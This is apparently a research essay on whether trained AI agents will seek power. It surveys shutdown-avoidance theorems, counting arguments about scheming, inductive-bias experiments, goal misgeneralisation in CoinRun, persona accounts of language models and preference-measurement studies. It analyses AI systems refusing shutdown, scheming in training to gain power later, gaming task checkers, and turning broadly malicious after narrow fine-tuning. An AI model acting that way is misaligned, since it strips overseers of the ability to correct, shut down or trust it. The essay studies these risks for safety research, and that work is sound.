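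It is also easy to misattribute the theorem's retargetability to the trained agent. Turner and Tadepalli state that retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. Suppose a company trains an agent with one reward function. Swapping some rewards before training might have produced a very different agent, but swapping them after training does nothing. The finished agent may be like one of their examples of a procedure that is not retargetable, a player who always takes the same action whatever the reward.

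The n-to-1 majority is therefore a majority of the ways the company could have set up training. This result has an advantage over the original theorems because it connects the training reward directly to behaviour, without assuming that the agent adopts the reward as its goal. But forecasting what the company's actual agent will do still requires some idea of how the company chose its reward function, and the earlier example of a designer who usually succeeds applies here too.

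### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that has finished training. They accept that its goal isn't drawn at random from all possible reward functions and may differ from the training reward. They then ask what follows if the goal only has to be consistent with what the agent did in training.

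Suppose a robot learned to carry parcels in one warehouse and its owners move it to a new building. The warehouse states are its training states, and the new building's states are unseen. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the robot's action in each training state is the best one available. If the robot always took parcels to the loading bay, the set excludes any reward function that makes it better to drop them in the corridor. The set may include a reward function that rewards delivery to the bay, whatever numbers that function assigns to rooms in the new building.

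In the new building, the robot faces what Krakovna and Kramar call the shutdown setting. One action leads to a terminal state, where the robot is off for good. The others lead to states it has never seen. Some of these are recurrent, meaning the robot can follow a policy that is certain to keep bringing it back to them. A room where it can stay is recurrent, and so is a charging point on a route it can keep repeating.

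The proof compares the one-off reward for shutdown with the repeated reward for a recurrent state. Let V be the robot's expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted. If the robot can reach a room in three steps and then stay there, V for that room is γ²/(1 − γ), counting from the next step, or 8.1 when γ = 0.9.

Suppose a goal gives shutdown a reward of 10, the room a reward of 1 and everything else in the building 0. Shutting down is worth 10 and living in the room is worth 8.1, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 1 and living in the room is worth 81, so the robot stays on. The same thing happens in general when V is above 1. If the robot favours shutdown, the reward for shutdown must be greater than V times the reward for the room, which makes it the larger of the two. The swap gives that larger reward to the room, which the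 robot can visit repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

Both rewards belong to unseen states, so swapping them doesn't change any rewards in the warehouse. The new goal leads to the same actions there as the old one, so it stays in the training-compatible set. Training enters the theorem here, because a goal counts as plausible whenever it fits the training behaviour. This definition satisfies the closure condition, which requires that permuting a plausible goal give another plausible goal.

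The count then works as before. If the new building has nine suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has nine partners that favour staying on. Ignoring ties, at least nine-tenths of the goals in each orbit favour staying on. With n such states, the share is at least n/(n + 1). If training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, the robot avoids shutdown with a probability of at least 90%.

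*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats Krakovna and Kramar's setting as one of several in which researchers have proved that power-seeking occurs, but observes that their result "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it". Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and invite others to relax them. Tarsney points out that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and environments. Krakovna and Kramar have the narrower aim of predicting what a trained agent will do in a new situation, and strong assumptions are acceptable for this if they are true of the agent.

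### How the model pays for shutdown

The robot receives the reward for shutdown only once but the reward for a recurrent state at every visit, which makes shutdown much less likely to be optimal. Suppose that at its next step the robot can shut down or enter any of nine rooms and stay there, with γ at 0.9. Staying in a room is then worth ten times the room's reward, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times that of every room. With uniform IID rewards, the probability of this is one in ten billion. If the robot also received the shutdown reward at every later step, as in the models of Turner and colleagues, the probability would be one in ten.

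Counting the reward for shutdown only once makes sense for a goal such as scoring points in a game, because the points stop when the game does. It makes less sense for a goal about the world, such as keeping the people in a building safe, because the agent may care about their safety for years after its own shutdown. If the model counted reward for those years too, the proof would still work for rooms where the robot can stay, provided γ is close enough to 1. It would fail for a charging point that the robot can visit only on every tenth step, because the robot would receive the shutdown reward on every step but the charging reward on only one step in ten.

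The assumption that no reward is negative matters for the same reason. Suppose every reward in the new building lies between −2 and −1, and γ is 0.9. The robot's total reward is at most −10 if it stays on and at least −2 if it shuts down. It therefore shuts down under every permutation of the rewards, so the whole orbit favours shutdown. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) describe an agent of this type from earlier work. Its reward is zero in the shutdown state and negative everywhere else, so it shuts down as soon as it can. They consider it fairly safe but not very useful.

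In many models of endless tasks, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change what the agent should do. But here it can turn a robot that nearly always refuses shutdown into one that always accepts it. So anyone applying the theorem to a real system needs a reason to think that continuing to operate is good rather than bad for the system's own goal.

The discount rate γ has to be high enough for V to exceed 1. For the room three steps away, V falls from 8.1 to 0.5 if γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the swap may then fail. As γ rises, more recurrent states qualify, so n and the guaranteed majority both grow. Assuming a high γ is reasonable for agents built for long projects, but much less so for a system that considers only its next few actions.

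### Can the agent get back to familiar ground?

Krakovna and Kramar assume that no training state is reachable from the new situation. This is an extreme case of distributional shift, the difference between the situations a system trained on and those it encounters later. The assumption guarantees that the training behaviour does not determine the reward of any state the robot can reach.

The proof also requires that the new states can't be reached from the training states, which the stated assumption doesn't guarantee. Suppose a door in the warehouse led to the new building and the robot never went through it. If a swap gave one of the new rooms a very high reward, the best choice could be to leave the parcels and go through the door. The swapped goal would then conflict with what the robot did in training, so it would no longer be in the compatible set.

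If an agent could have reached a new situation during training and didn't, that is some evidence about how much it values being there. A robot gives no such evidence if its owners have to carry it to the new building, but a software agent does if it could have copied itself to another machine on each of a million training runs and never did. The evidence is weak if the agent didn't know how to copy itself or expected its developers to catch it. Still, whenever an agent could have reached the new states from the training states, fewer goals are compatible with its training than the theorem assumes.

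### Does the agent have a goal at all?

Krakovna and Kramar treat goals as internal representations of outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours, and they simplify these to a reward function. If the robot has such representations and uses them to choose its actions, it makes sense to ask what they imply in a new building. If it has only a large collection of habits, each triggered by something it saw in the warehouse, the only answer may be whatever those habits happen to produce.

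A weaker interpretation requires only that the robot's behaviour be optimal for some reward function in the compatible set, and makes no claim about the robot's internals. One such function fits the warehouse and gives 0 to every state in the new building, which makes shutting down, staying on and going round in circles equally good there. On this interpretation, the assumption therefore rules out no behaviour in the new building, and the prediction comes entirely from how the model draws a goal from the set.

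### The random draw has moved

The IID calculations drew the rewards of all states at random, but in this theorem training constrains the rewards of familiar states and only the rest are random. A uniform draw isn't well defined when rewards can be any real number, so Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, suggests limiting rewards to a finite range and rounding them. The argument also holds under a weaker condition, that swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the recurrent states never changes a goal's probability.

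Thorstad thinks even this is implausible, because it means that what the agent learned in training has no bearing on how it values states it hasn't seen. Someone who comes across an unattended albino pet snake will normally leave it alone, even if they have never seen an albino snake before, because they have learned about theft, pets and other people's property. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn features that connect old cases with new ones, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He adds that Krakovna and Kramar don't argue that shutdown settings are common, or that an agent in one would cause a catastrophe.

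The robot shows that a swap can produce a goal the trained system couldn't have. Suppose the robot's goal depends on a single feature, whether it is complying with its latest order, with a reward of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. In the new building its operator orders it to shut down, and it can reach the nine recurrent states only by ignoring the order, so it shuts down. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and the fourth room gives a goal that rewards compliance throughout the warehouse but, in the new building, rewards only being in the fourth room against orders. This goal fits the training data perfectly, but it is no longer about compliance, so a system that represents its goal in terms of compliance couldn't have it.

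So at least nine-tenths of the goals in the orbit favour refusing shutdown, while every goal that rewards only compliance favours accepting it. Features can also make the result worse than the theorem suggests. Suppose the robot's goal depends only on how many parcels it moves, and it can move parcels in all nine rooms but not while it is off. Then every compatible goal favours refusing. Thorstad's argument therefore defeats the argument from swaps, but it doesn't show that a system will learn the features its developers wanted.

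### How much freedom does training leave?

Even if a goal uses sensible features, training may not determine how much each one counts. Suppose the robot values obeying an order at *a* and each parcel it moves at *b*. In the warehouse, it never had to give up more than two parcels to obey an order, so its perfect obedience there shows only that *a* is at least 2*b*. If refusing to shut down in the new building would let it move a parcel at every step, refusal is worth 10*b* at γ = 0.9. A robot with *a* between 2*b* and 10*b* would obey every order in training and then refuse the order to shut down.

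This supports Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion better than their own uniform draw does. It requires only a new situation in which disobedience benefits the agent more than it ever did before, not strange exceptions for particular rooms. An agent that might gain lasting control over its own operation would be in such a situation. Developers can't safely include a real one in training, and although they can include imitations, a capable agent might recognise them. Thorstad accepts that present training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and that adding more could improve safety, but he correctly says that the theorem doesn't show this.

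Krakovna and Kramar's own example of freedom after training is similar. In the video game CoinRun, agents that had always found the coin at the end of a level kept running to the end when researchers put the coin elsewhere. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training data, and each is based on an obvious feature. But a uniform distribution over rewards for unseen states would put most of its weight on goals that favour neither the coin nor the end of the level.

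Gunter and colleagues instead ask what happens if the new situation closely resembles the old one. They first consider agents that come close to maximising a known reward function. Suppose every policy within some margin of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin then shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless the agent can "play dead". Playing dead means entering a state that is almost indistinguishable from shutdown but that the agent can later leave. An arbitrarily small change that creates such a state can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does.

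Their other result covers systems such as language models, whose outputs change only gradually as the numerical representation of their input changes. For these systems, they prove a limit on how fast the probability of failing to shut down can rise as inputs move away from those in testing. Unlike this result, the one about near-optimal agents requires a reward function, and it offers no protection if the agent has learned a different goal from the one its developers believe it has.

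Real deployments lie between these extremes. A new user's request for help with a spreadsheet is close to thousands of training examples, so Gunter and colleagues' assumptions fit better there. An agent's first real opportunity to prevent its own shutdown may be very different from anything in training, but it will still involve orders, people and consequences that the agent has encountered before, so the complete freedom over unseen states that Krakovna and Kramar assume is unlikely even there.

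To help settle how much freedom training leaves in the rewards of unseen states, researchers could train many copies of the robot on the same data from different random starting points and then put them all in the new building. If those rewards were free, the copies' choices would vary widely. With nine equally accessible rooms, two copies that both refused to shut down would choose the same room about one time in nine. Copies whose goals relied on the same features would mostly make the same choice. That choice might still be to refuse, so researchers would also have to vary how much the robot loses by obeying, both in training and afterwards, and find how large the loss must be before it stops obeying.

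## Which goals does gradient descent favour among those that fit the training data?

Whether copies of a robot would behave alike in a new building depends on which behaviours training favours among those that fit the data. Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient descent sets these numbers. Starting from random values, it measures the network's error on some training examples, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A great many settings of the parameters usually fit the examples equally well, and a learning method's tendency to settle on some of them rather than others is called its inductive bias.

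### The argument over counting schemers

Much of the debate about this bias concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well in training only because it expects this to help it gain power later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* describes a counting argument for expecting it. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until it can safely stop. So most of the possible models that earn high reward are schemers, and training will probably produce one. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version: there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training avoids them.

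The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. There are vastly more networks that memorise their training examples than networks that learn the pattern in them, because a network that has learned the pattern has to give particular answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised the examples can give any answers.

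Caballero and colleagues trained networks in 2022 to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so fitting 992 training problems leaves about 10^430,096,561 ways to answer the rest. One picked at random would have roughly a one in 10^185,000,000 chance of getting even half of the remaining problems right. The trained networks still generalised to new problems. If these counts determined how well networks generalise, bigger networks should also do worse, because they can represent more of the bad solutions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

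Networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by "poisoning" networks, which means adding a term to the training objective that rewards mistakes on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Some were very close to the solution that ordinary training finds. In one case Belrose and Pope describe, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, while the bad solutions around it scored below 53% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

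Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities of each kind. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The addition example is a serious problem for any argument that counts functions (complete lists of which output goes with which input). The same objection applies to Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw over the rewards of unseen states, because networks that filled in missing sums that way couldn't add. But the example supports a much weaker claim than 0.1%. It shows that gradient descent has a strong bias, without showing which goals the bias favours.

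### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, says that Belrose and Pope made a "subtle but basic mathematical mistake". In the comments on their essay, he argues that a sound argument would count programs, or settings of a network's parameters, because many of these can compute the same function.

Suppose every program is a string of 100 bits. A program that fits a straight line to some data might need 20 bits. The other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ strings produce that line. A program that memorises the data might need 60 bits, with the other 40 determining its answers on all other inputs. This gives 2⁴⁰ different memorising functions, each produced by only one string. The memorising functions outnumber the line by about a trillion to one, yet a random string that fits the data is about a trillion times as likely to produce the line as to memorise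 the data.

Counting this way correctly predicts that networks generalise. Hubinger thinks it may also predict scheming. Suppose it takes 30 bits to specify the goal that developers want and 45 bits to specify any particular long-term goal. Of those 45 bits, 20 give the model some long-term goal and the other 25 specify which one. Each long-term goal is then far less probable than the intended goal, but there are 2²⁵ of them, and together they are 1,024 times as probable as the intended goal.

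The result depends on the scheming goal taking fewer bits (20) than the non-scheming one (30), and Hubinger accepts that people could dispute this. Another commenter pointed out that the argument includes only one goal that earns high reward without scheming. There might be many, since a model could care about something that closely tracks reward without having any long-term aims. If there were 1,024 such goals, each taking 30 bits, scheming and non-scheming would be equally likely.

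Belrose objected that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size and structure, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger replied that he would be happy to count parameter settings directly, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively. So he has a better method of counting than the one Belrose and Pope criticise, but no figures for how many settings produce schemers.

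### Does good generalisation say anything about goals?

Carlsmith replied that counting can fail in one case and still be a reasonable guide in another. Suppose a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know about Bob is that he ate at one of them on Saturday. He probably ate at a Chinese restaurant. Then we learn that he played golf last week, even though the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but a Chinese restaurant is still the best guess for Saturday, and we would need evidence about his taste in food to change it.

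Gradient descent's bias against memorising is evidence against scheming only if whatever causes that bias also works against schemers. Carlsmith doesn't see why it would. A schemer handles new problems as competently as the training problems, and it pursues the same goal in both.

This seems to be the strongest reply to the addition example. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with abilities that work in new situations, so the fact that abilities generalise is weak evidence about which goal a system has. Carlsmith grants that direct evidence about what gradient descent favours could quickly outweigh any count. Belrose and Pope offer some. They say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. If this tendency is strong enough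 in large models, it would be evidence against scheming, but not against an agent that openly pursues the wrong goal all the time.

### Measuring what training finds

A more direct approach is to measure the bias. Suppose we chose a network's parameters at random many times and kept only the networks that fit the training data. The more parameter settings compute a function, the more often it would appear. The share of settings that compute a function is its parameter volume. If gradient descent finds functions in the same proportions as this random sampling, its bias comes mostly from the network's design, and parameter volume is the right quantity to measure.

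Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this with a small network that learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images from different random starting points, stopping each run once the network got all of them right, and recorded how it labelled 100 new images. Sampling random parameters until some fit all 10,000 images would have taken too long, so they used Gaussian processes, a mathematical approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks, to estimate how such parameters would label the new images.

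There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to label the 100 new images, and more than half of them get between 47 and 53 images wrong. Yet a few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the training runs. The same labellings dominated the estimate for random choice, and the two probabilities for each typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The trained networks got 1.9% of the new images wrong on average, compared with 1.6% for random choice. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement with other network designs and variants of gradient descent, using film reviews, radar data and pictures of clothes. They concluded that most of the bias exists before training starts.

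This supports Hubinger's view of what to count. It is also evidence against counting functions or goals without looking at how networks represent them, because the labellings that training found were much more likely than the average labelling.

A second experiment, in Mingard, Rees and colleagues' *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), tested whether networks generalise because of a bias towards simple rules. Each rule took seven yes-or-no inputs and returned a yes or a no. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a rule is a list of 128 answers, and the researchers measured its complexity by how far the list could be compressed. They trained networks on 64 of the answers and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any set of 64 training answers.

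In one type of network, making the initial random parameters larger weakened the preference for simple rules. These networks made significantly more mistakes than those with the stronger preference when the true rule was simple, and both versions did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random from all the rules that fitted the training data did no better than chance.

They explain the difference by comparing how fast the number of rules grows with complexity and how fast each rule's probability falls. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of rules, so a learner has to halve each rule's probability with every extra bit to keep complex rules from dominating. The network with the stronger preference roughly did this. The other network still made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but this didn't offset the much larger number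 of complex rules.

This is roughly what a simplicity prior does, and here researchers can measure simplicity by compressibility, which they can calculate without first seeing what the network learns. So far, though, this measure applies only to lists of 128 answers, not to goals.

Mingard and colleagues also found that when networks with the stronger preference for simplicity learned the wrong rule, it was usually simpler than the true one. The wrong rules learned by networks with the weaker preference were usually more complex than the true one. A network with a strong bias towards simplicity therefore tends to err by missing a complication that the training data didn't make clear.

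Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate volumes for larger networks in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from a trained network, move its parameters in many random directions, and measure how far they can go before the outputs change by more than a small amount. From these distances they estimate the volume of the region in which the network behaves almost the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate that random initial parameters have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this region.

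Comparisons between networks are more informative than this number. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each, one normally and one poisoned to do badly on held-out images. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume. Its volume had been larger for much of training, but fell below the other's after about 30,000 steps, around the time its performance on new images got much worse. They could detect the difference without using the images the poisoning targeted. This fits the idea that solutions that generalise take up more of the parameter space.

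The simplest version of the method usually gives estimates that are too low by millions of orders of magnitude, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their improved version gets to the true value. They also think real training probably doesn't sample solutions exactly in proportion to volume. They hope such estimates will eventually help to detect scheming, but they compared a network that generalises well with one that generalises badly. Settling the dispute between Belrose and Hubinger would require comparing networks that are equally capable but have different goals.

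### The agent that ran past the coin

The game CoinRun provides a small example of a choice between goals that fit the training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents kept running to the right-hand end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its developers were rewarding.

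One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that placing the coin at random in just a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix the problem. This is surprising if goals are drawn at random from those that fit the data. The extra episodes rule out "always run right", but they leave a vast number of other policies. The agent learned to go for the coin, when it could have learned to chase the coin only in the levels where it had seen it move and to run right everywhere else.

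Both versions of the agent therefore learned something simple. The first learned a proxy, something that correlates with the intended goal in training but may not later. Its mistake was like those of the networks that learned a rule simpler than the true one.

It is reassuring that the experiment needed little data to correct the proxy, but Langosco and colleagues already knew which two things to separate and could do so easily. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising "the way humans want", because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. A critic replied that the bias has nothing to do with what people want. In the critic's view, people have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalise, and when it goes wrong, they collect more varied data and try again. The two CoinRun agents fit this account better. Both were rewarded for getting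 the coin, but only the agent with more varied training did what its developers wanted.

The CoinRun agent did not recognise that it was in training, but a more capable system might. Steven Byrnes, another commenter on the essay, pointed out that a scheming model could give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so more varied training data wouldn't necessarily reveal the goal. He added that the CoinRun agents were far from capable of such scheming.

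### Simple functions and simple goals

The measurements are about functions from inputs to outputs. To draw conclusions about goals from them, we need to know how a network's goal contributes to the complexity of everything it does.

The easiest case is a system with separate parts, one that holds the goal and another that works out how to achieve it. Suppose two such systems have identical skills, but one has a goal that takes 10 fewer bits to describe. Under a simplicity prior, that system is about a thousand times as likely, however complicated the skills are. People who make arguments about the simplicity of goals usually have something like this in mind, and if networks were built this way, we could learn a good deal about goals from evidence about functions.

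Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks contain a general-purpose planner that could serve any goal. Such a planner would use a lot of the network's capacity, because it would have to store information that is useless for the tasks the network faces. They think a trained network instead has many habits triggered by different situations, and that people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

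They argue that even an explicit objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what it does. A hospital planning system might ask a language model for many plans for an operation, estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the plan with the lowest estimate. Its objective, to minimise the chance of a lawsuit, is short. But if the system considers an enormous number of plans, it will probably pick one that exploits a flaw in the estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They see no reason it would come up with a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery, since blackmail isn't among the simple features that separated safe plans from risky ones in its training data.

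The example is a good warning against inferring a system's behaviour from its internal objective, but it is less convincing as a general claim about future systems. This planner can't learn from what happens or investigate why its estimates are wrong, and developers are trying to build agents that do both. Carlsmith points out that people buy a flight to New York because they want to go there and know that the flight will take them. If AI agents plan this way, their explicit goals will explain a lot of their behaviour.

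Even in a system with a separate goal, the length of the goal in English may be a poor guide to how complex it is for the system. "Get the coin" is as short as "go to the right-hand end", but an agent that sees only the pixels on the screen has to recognise the coin to pursue the first, and can pursue the second without it. "Make paperclips" is short, but an agent that schemes to make paperclips also needs to understand its training, work out what its developers want to see, and judge when it can stop pretending. For a small network, these abilities would add a lot of complexity. Byrnes argues that a very capable system will have most of them anyway, because they are useful for other things. Scheming would then add much less complexity, so a result from small networks might not carry over to very capable systems.

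The evidence suggests that learned goals will tend to involve features that are easy for the network to compute and that correlated with reward in training. This makes the random exceptions in Krakovna and Kramar's model very unlikely, but not power-seeking, because such a feature could be the right-hand end of a game level or the amount of money in an account. It could also be survival, as in Turner's scenario where agents come to value staying alive because it correlated with reward. But if an agent's training includes many tasks in which it earns full reward by finishing early or stopping when told, valuing survival no longer fits the data, and the same bias towards simplicity could favour a goal that lets the agent stop.

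## What kinds of goals do language models trained on human text and feedback have?

The CoinRun agents started from random parameters, so they could only have learned what to pursue from the game and its reward. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and most current AI agents, learns from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rewards it for completing a task. Developers then train it further in stages that each reward something different.

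### What each stage of training rewards

In pretraining, the network receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). If it gives probability p to the token that follows, its error is −log p, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make this error smaller. This doesn't reward any effect on the world, because the documents already exist and no prediction can change how they continue.

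Predicting text well requires knowing what people want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has been quietly pursuing himself. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to keep track of both characters' aims. Anthropic makes the same point about emotions in Transformer Circuits Thread, where it publishes research on the inner workings of networks, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Pretraining therefore teaches a network to represent many goals without rewarding it for achieving any of them.

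Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes later. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. In the standard version, the predicted chance that people choose answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point means 73%. Training then moves the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. If this worked perfectly, each answer's new probability would be proportional to

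old probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1, and the model admits ignorance in 1% of its answers to some question. If those answers score 3 points above all the others, their share rises to 17%. If they score 10 points above, it rises to more than 99%. The result depends on both the scores and the starting point, and the starting point comes from human writing. The orbit count has no such starting point.

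RLHF might instil the goal of helping the user or of winning the raters' approval. These goals lead to the same answer most of the time, but flattery can win approval without helping anyone. The ratings are also flawed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters judged how harmful pairs of prompts were when both made the same request in different words, and the wording affected their judgements. A model that fits such ratings closely will learn which phrases alarm people as well as something about harm.

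In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program checks the result and assigns a reward, such as 1 if a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. One task can take hundreds of steps, so this stage rewards planning and persistence far more than RLHF on single answers does. It could teach a model to solve the task, or to do whatever makes the checker report success. Unlike in CoinRun, pursuing the unintended goal can earn more reward than pursuing the intended one, because a model that makes the checker wrongly report success gets the reward even on tasks it can't solve.

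The usual argument for power-seeking is also strongest at this stage. Models are trained on a huge variety of tasks, and power would help with many of them. They might therefore develop a preference for power, or a habit of reasoning that leads them to seek it whatever the task.

### Characters from the training text

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the claim that this argument shows power-seeking is inevitable. He thinks it is a vague story about incentives rather than a proof, and that it assumes a model has one narrow goal and pursues it purely by calculating consequences. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas", from pretraining. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas. It can also teach a model how to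 carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the method from the goal alone.

The power-seeking theorems don't require a narrow goal, since a reward function can value many things at once. But the theorems about optimal policies assume an agent that chooses actions by their results. If later training selects a character who asks permission before doing anything drastic, a theorem about the best way to reach a set of states may be of little use in predicting what the model will do.

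Marks and his co-authors, who also work at Anthropic, develop the idea in more detail. On their account, the network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, who answers the user. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. The account predicts that training on a narrow behaviour can change a model broadly if the behaviour suggests a certain kind of person.

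Several experiments fit the prediction. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. When they changed the requests to ask for insecure code, this wider change didn't appear. The code was much the same in both cases, but writing it on request suggests an obedient programmer rather than a malicious one. Wang and colleagues examined the internal activity of a model that had changed in this way and found a pattern that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The same pattern occurred when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

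In the most direct test that Marks and colleagues cite, Tice and colleagues (2026) changed the supposed cause by adding descriptions of AI systems to the pretraining text. The finished assistant behaved worse when the added descriptions were of bad behaviour and better when they were of good behaviour. Neither the theorems' random draws of goals nor a preference for goals with short descriptions would have predicted this.

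The persona view does not by itself make power-seeking unlikely. When Anthropic's researchers started a response from Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this, and think the model was drawing on stories about dangerous AI. They had supplied the idea of a secret, so the answer is poor evidence that the model has a secret goal, but it does show where a model gets a goal when it has to supply one. Amodei worries that a model could learn to rebel from science fiction, or could simply have a power-hungry personality, in which case it would want power for its own sake.

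How much of a model's behaviour comes from its persona is uncertain. Networks that learned chess and Go from scratch had no human characters to draw on, yet they play to win, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of it could do the same in language models. They imagine a model trained to keep users talking that learns to switch to whichever character holds each user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters had that goal. Their impression is that the persona view did not seem to become a worse guide to models' behaviour during 2025, when developers scaled up this kind of training, but they have not measured this.

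### Measuring what models prefer

If models have goals, their choices should form a pattern. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer A or B. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option.

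They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose the numbers that best reproduced the model's answers through the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time. A close fit means a single scale of value can summarise the model's choices.

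The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Their utilities for gambles were also close to the average utility of the possible results, as they would be for an agent that maximises expected utility.

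Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

Other researchers doubt that the forced choices measure values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on two scales. It ranked the countries unequally on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way or the other, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and let them answer neutrally, which they did between 48% and 100% of the time.

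The model may have learned to give neutral answers because raters liked them. Mazeika and colleagues anticipate this, noting that a model may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so they haven't shown that the rates would disappear. But a preference that a model expresses only when it can't decline to answer is unlikely to be a goal it would go out of its way to pursue.

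Small changes in how a question is presented can also change a model's answers. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the options on an opinion survey, or asked for a number instead of the full text, the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

A larger problem is that the preferences depend on the task the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested five models' preferences over 50 outcomes, either with bare questions or with decisions the model had to make while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts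 was 2.47 times the lowest.

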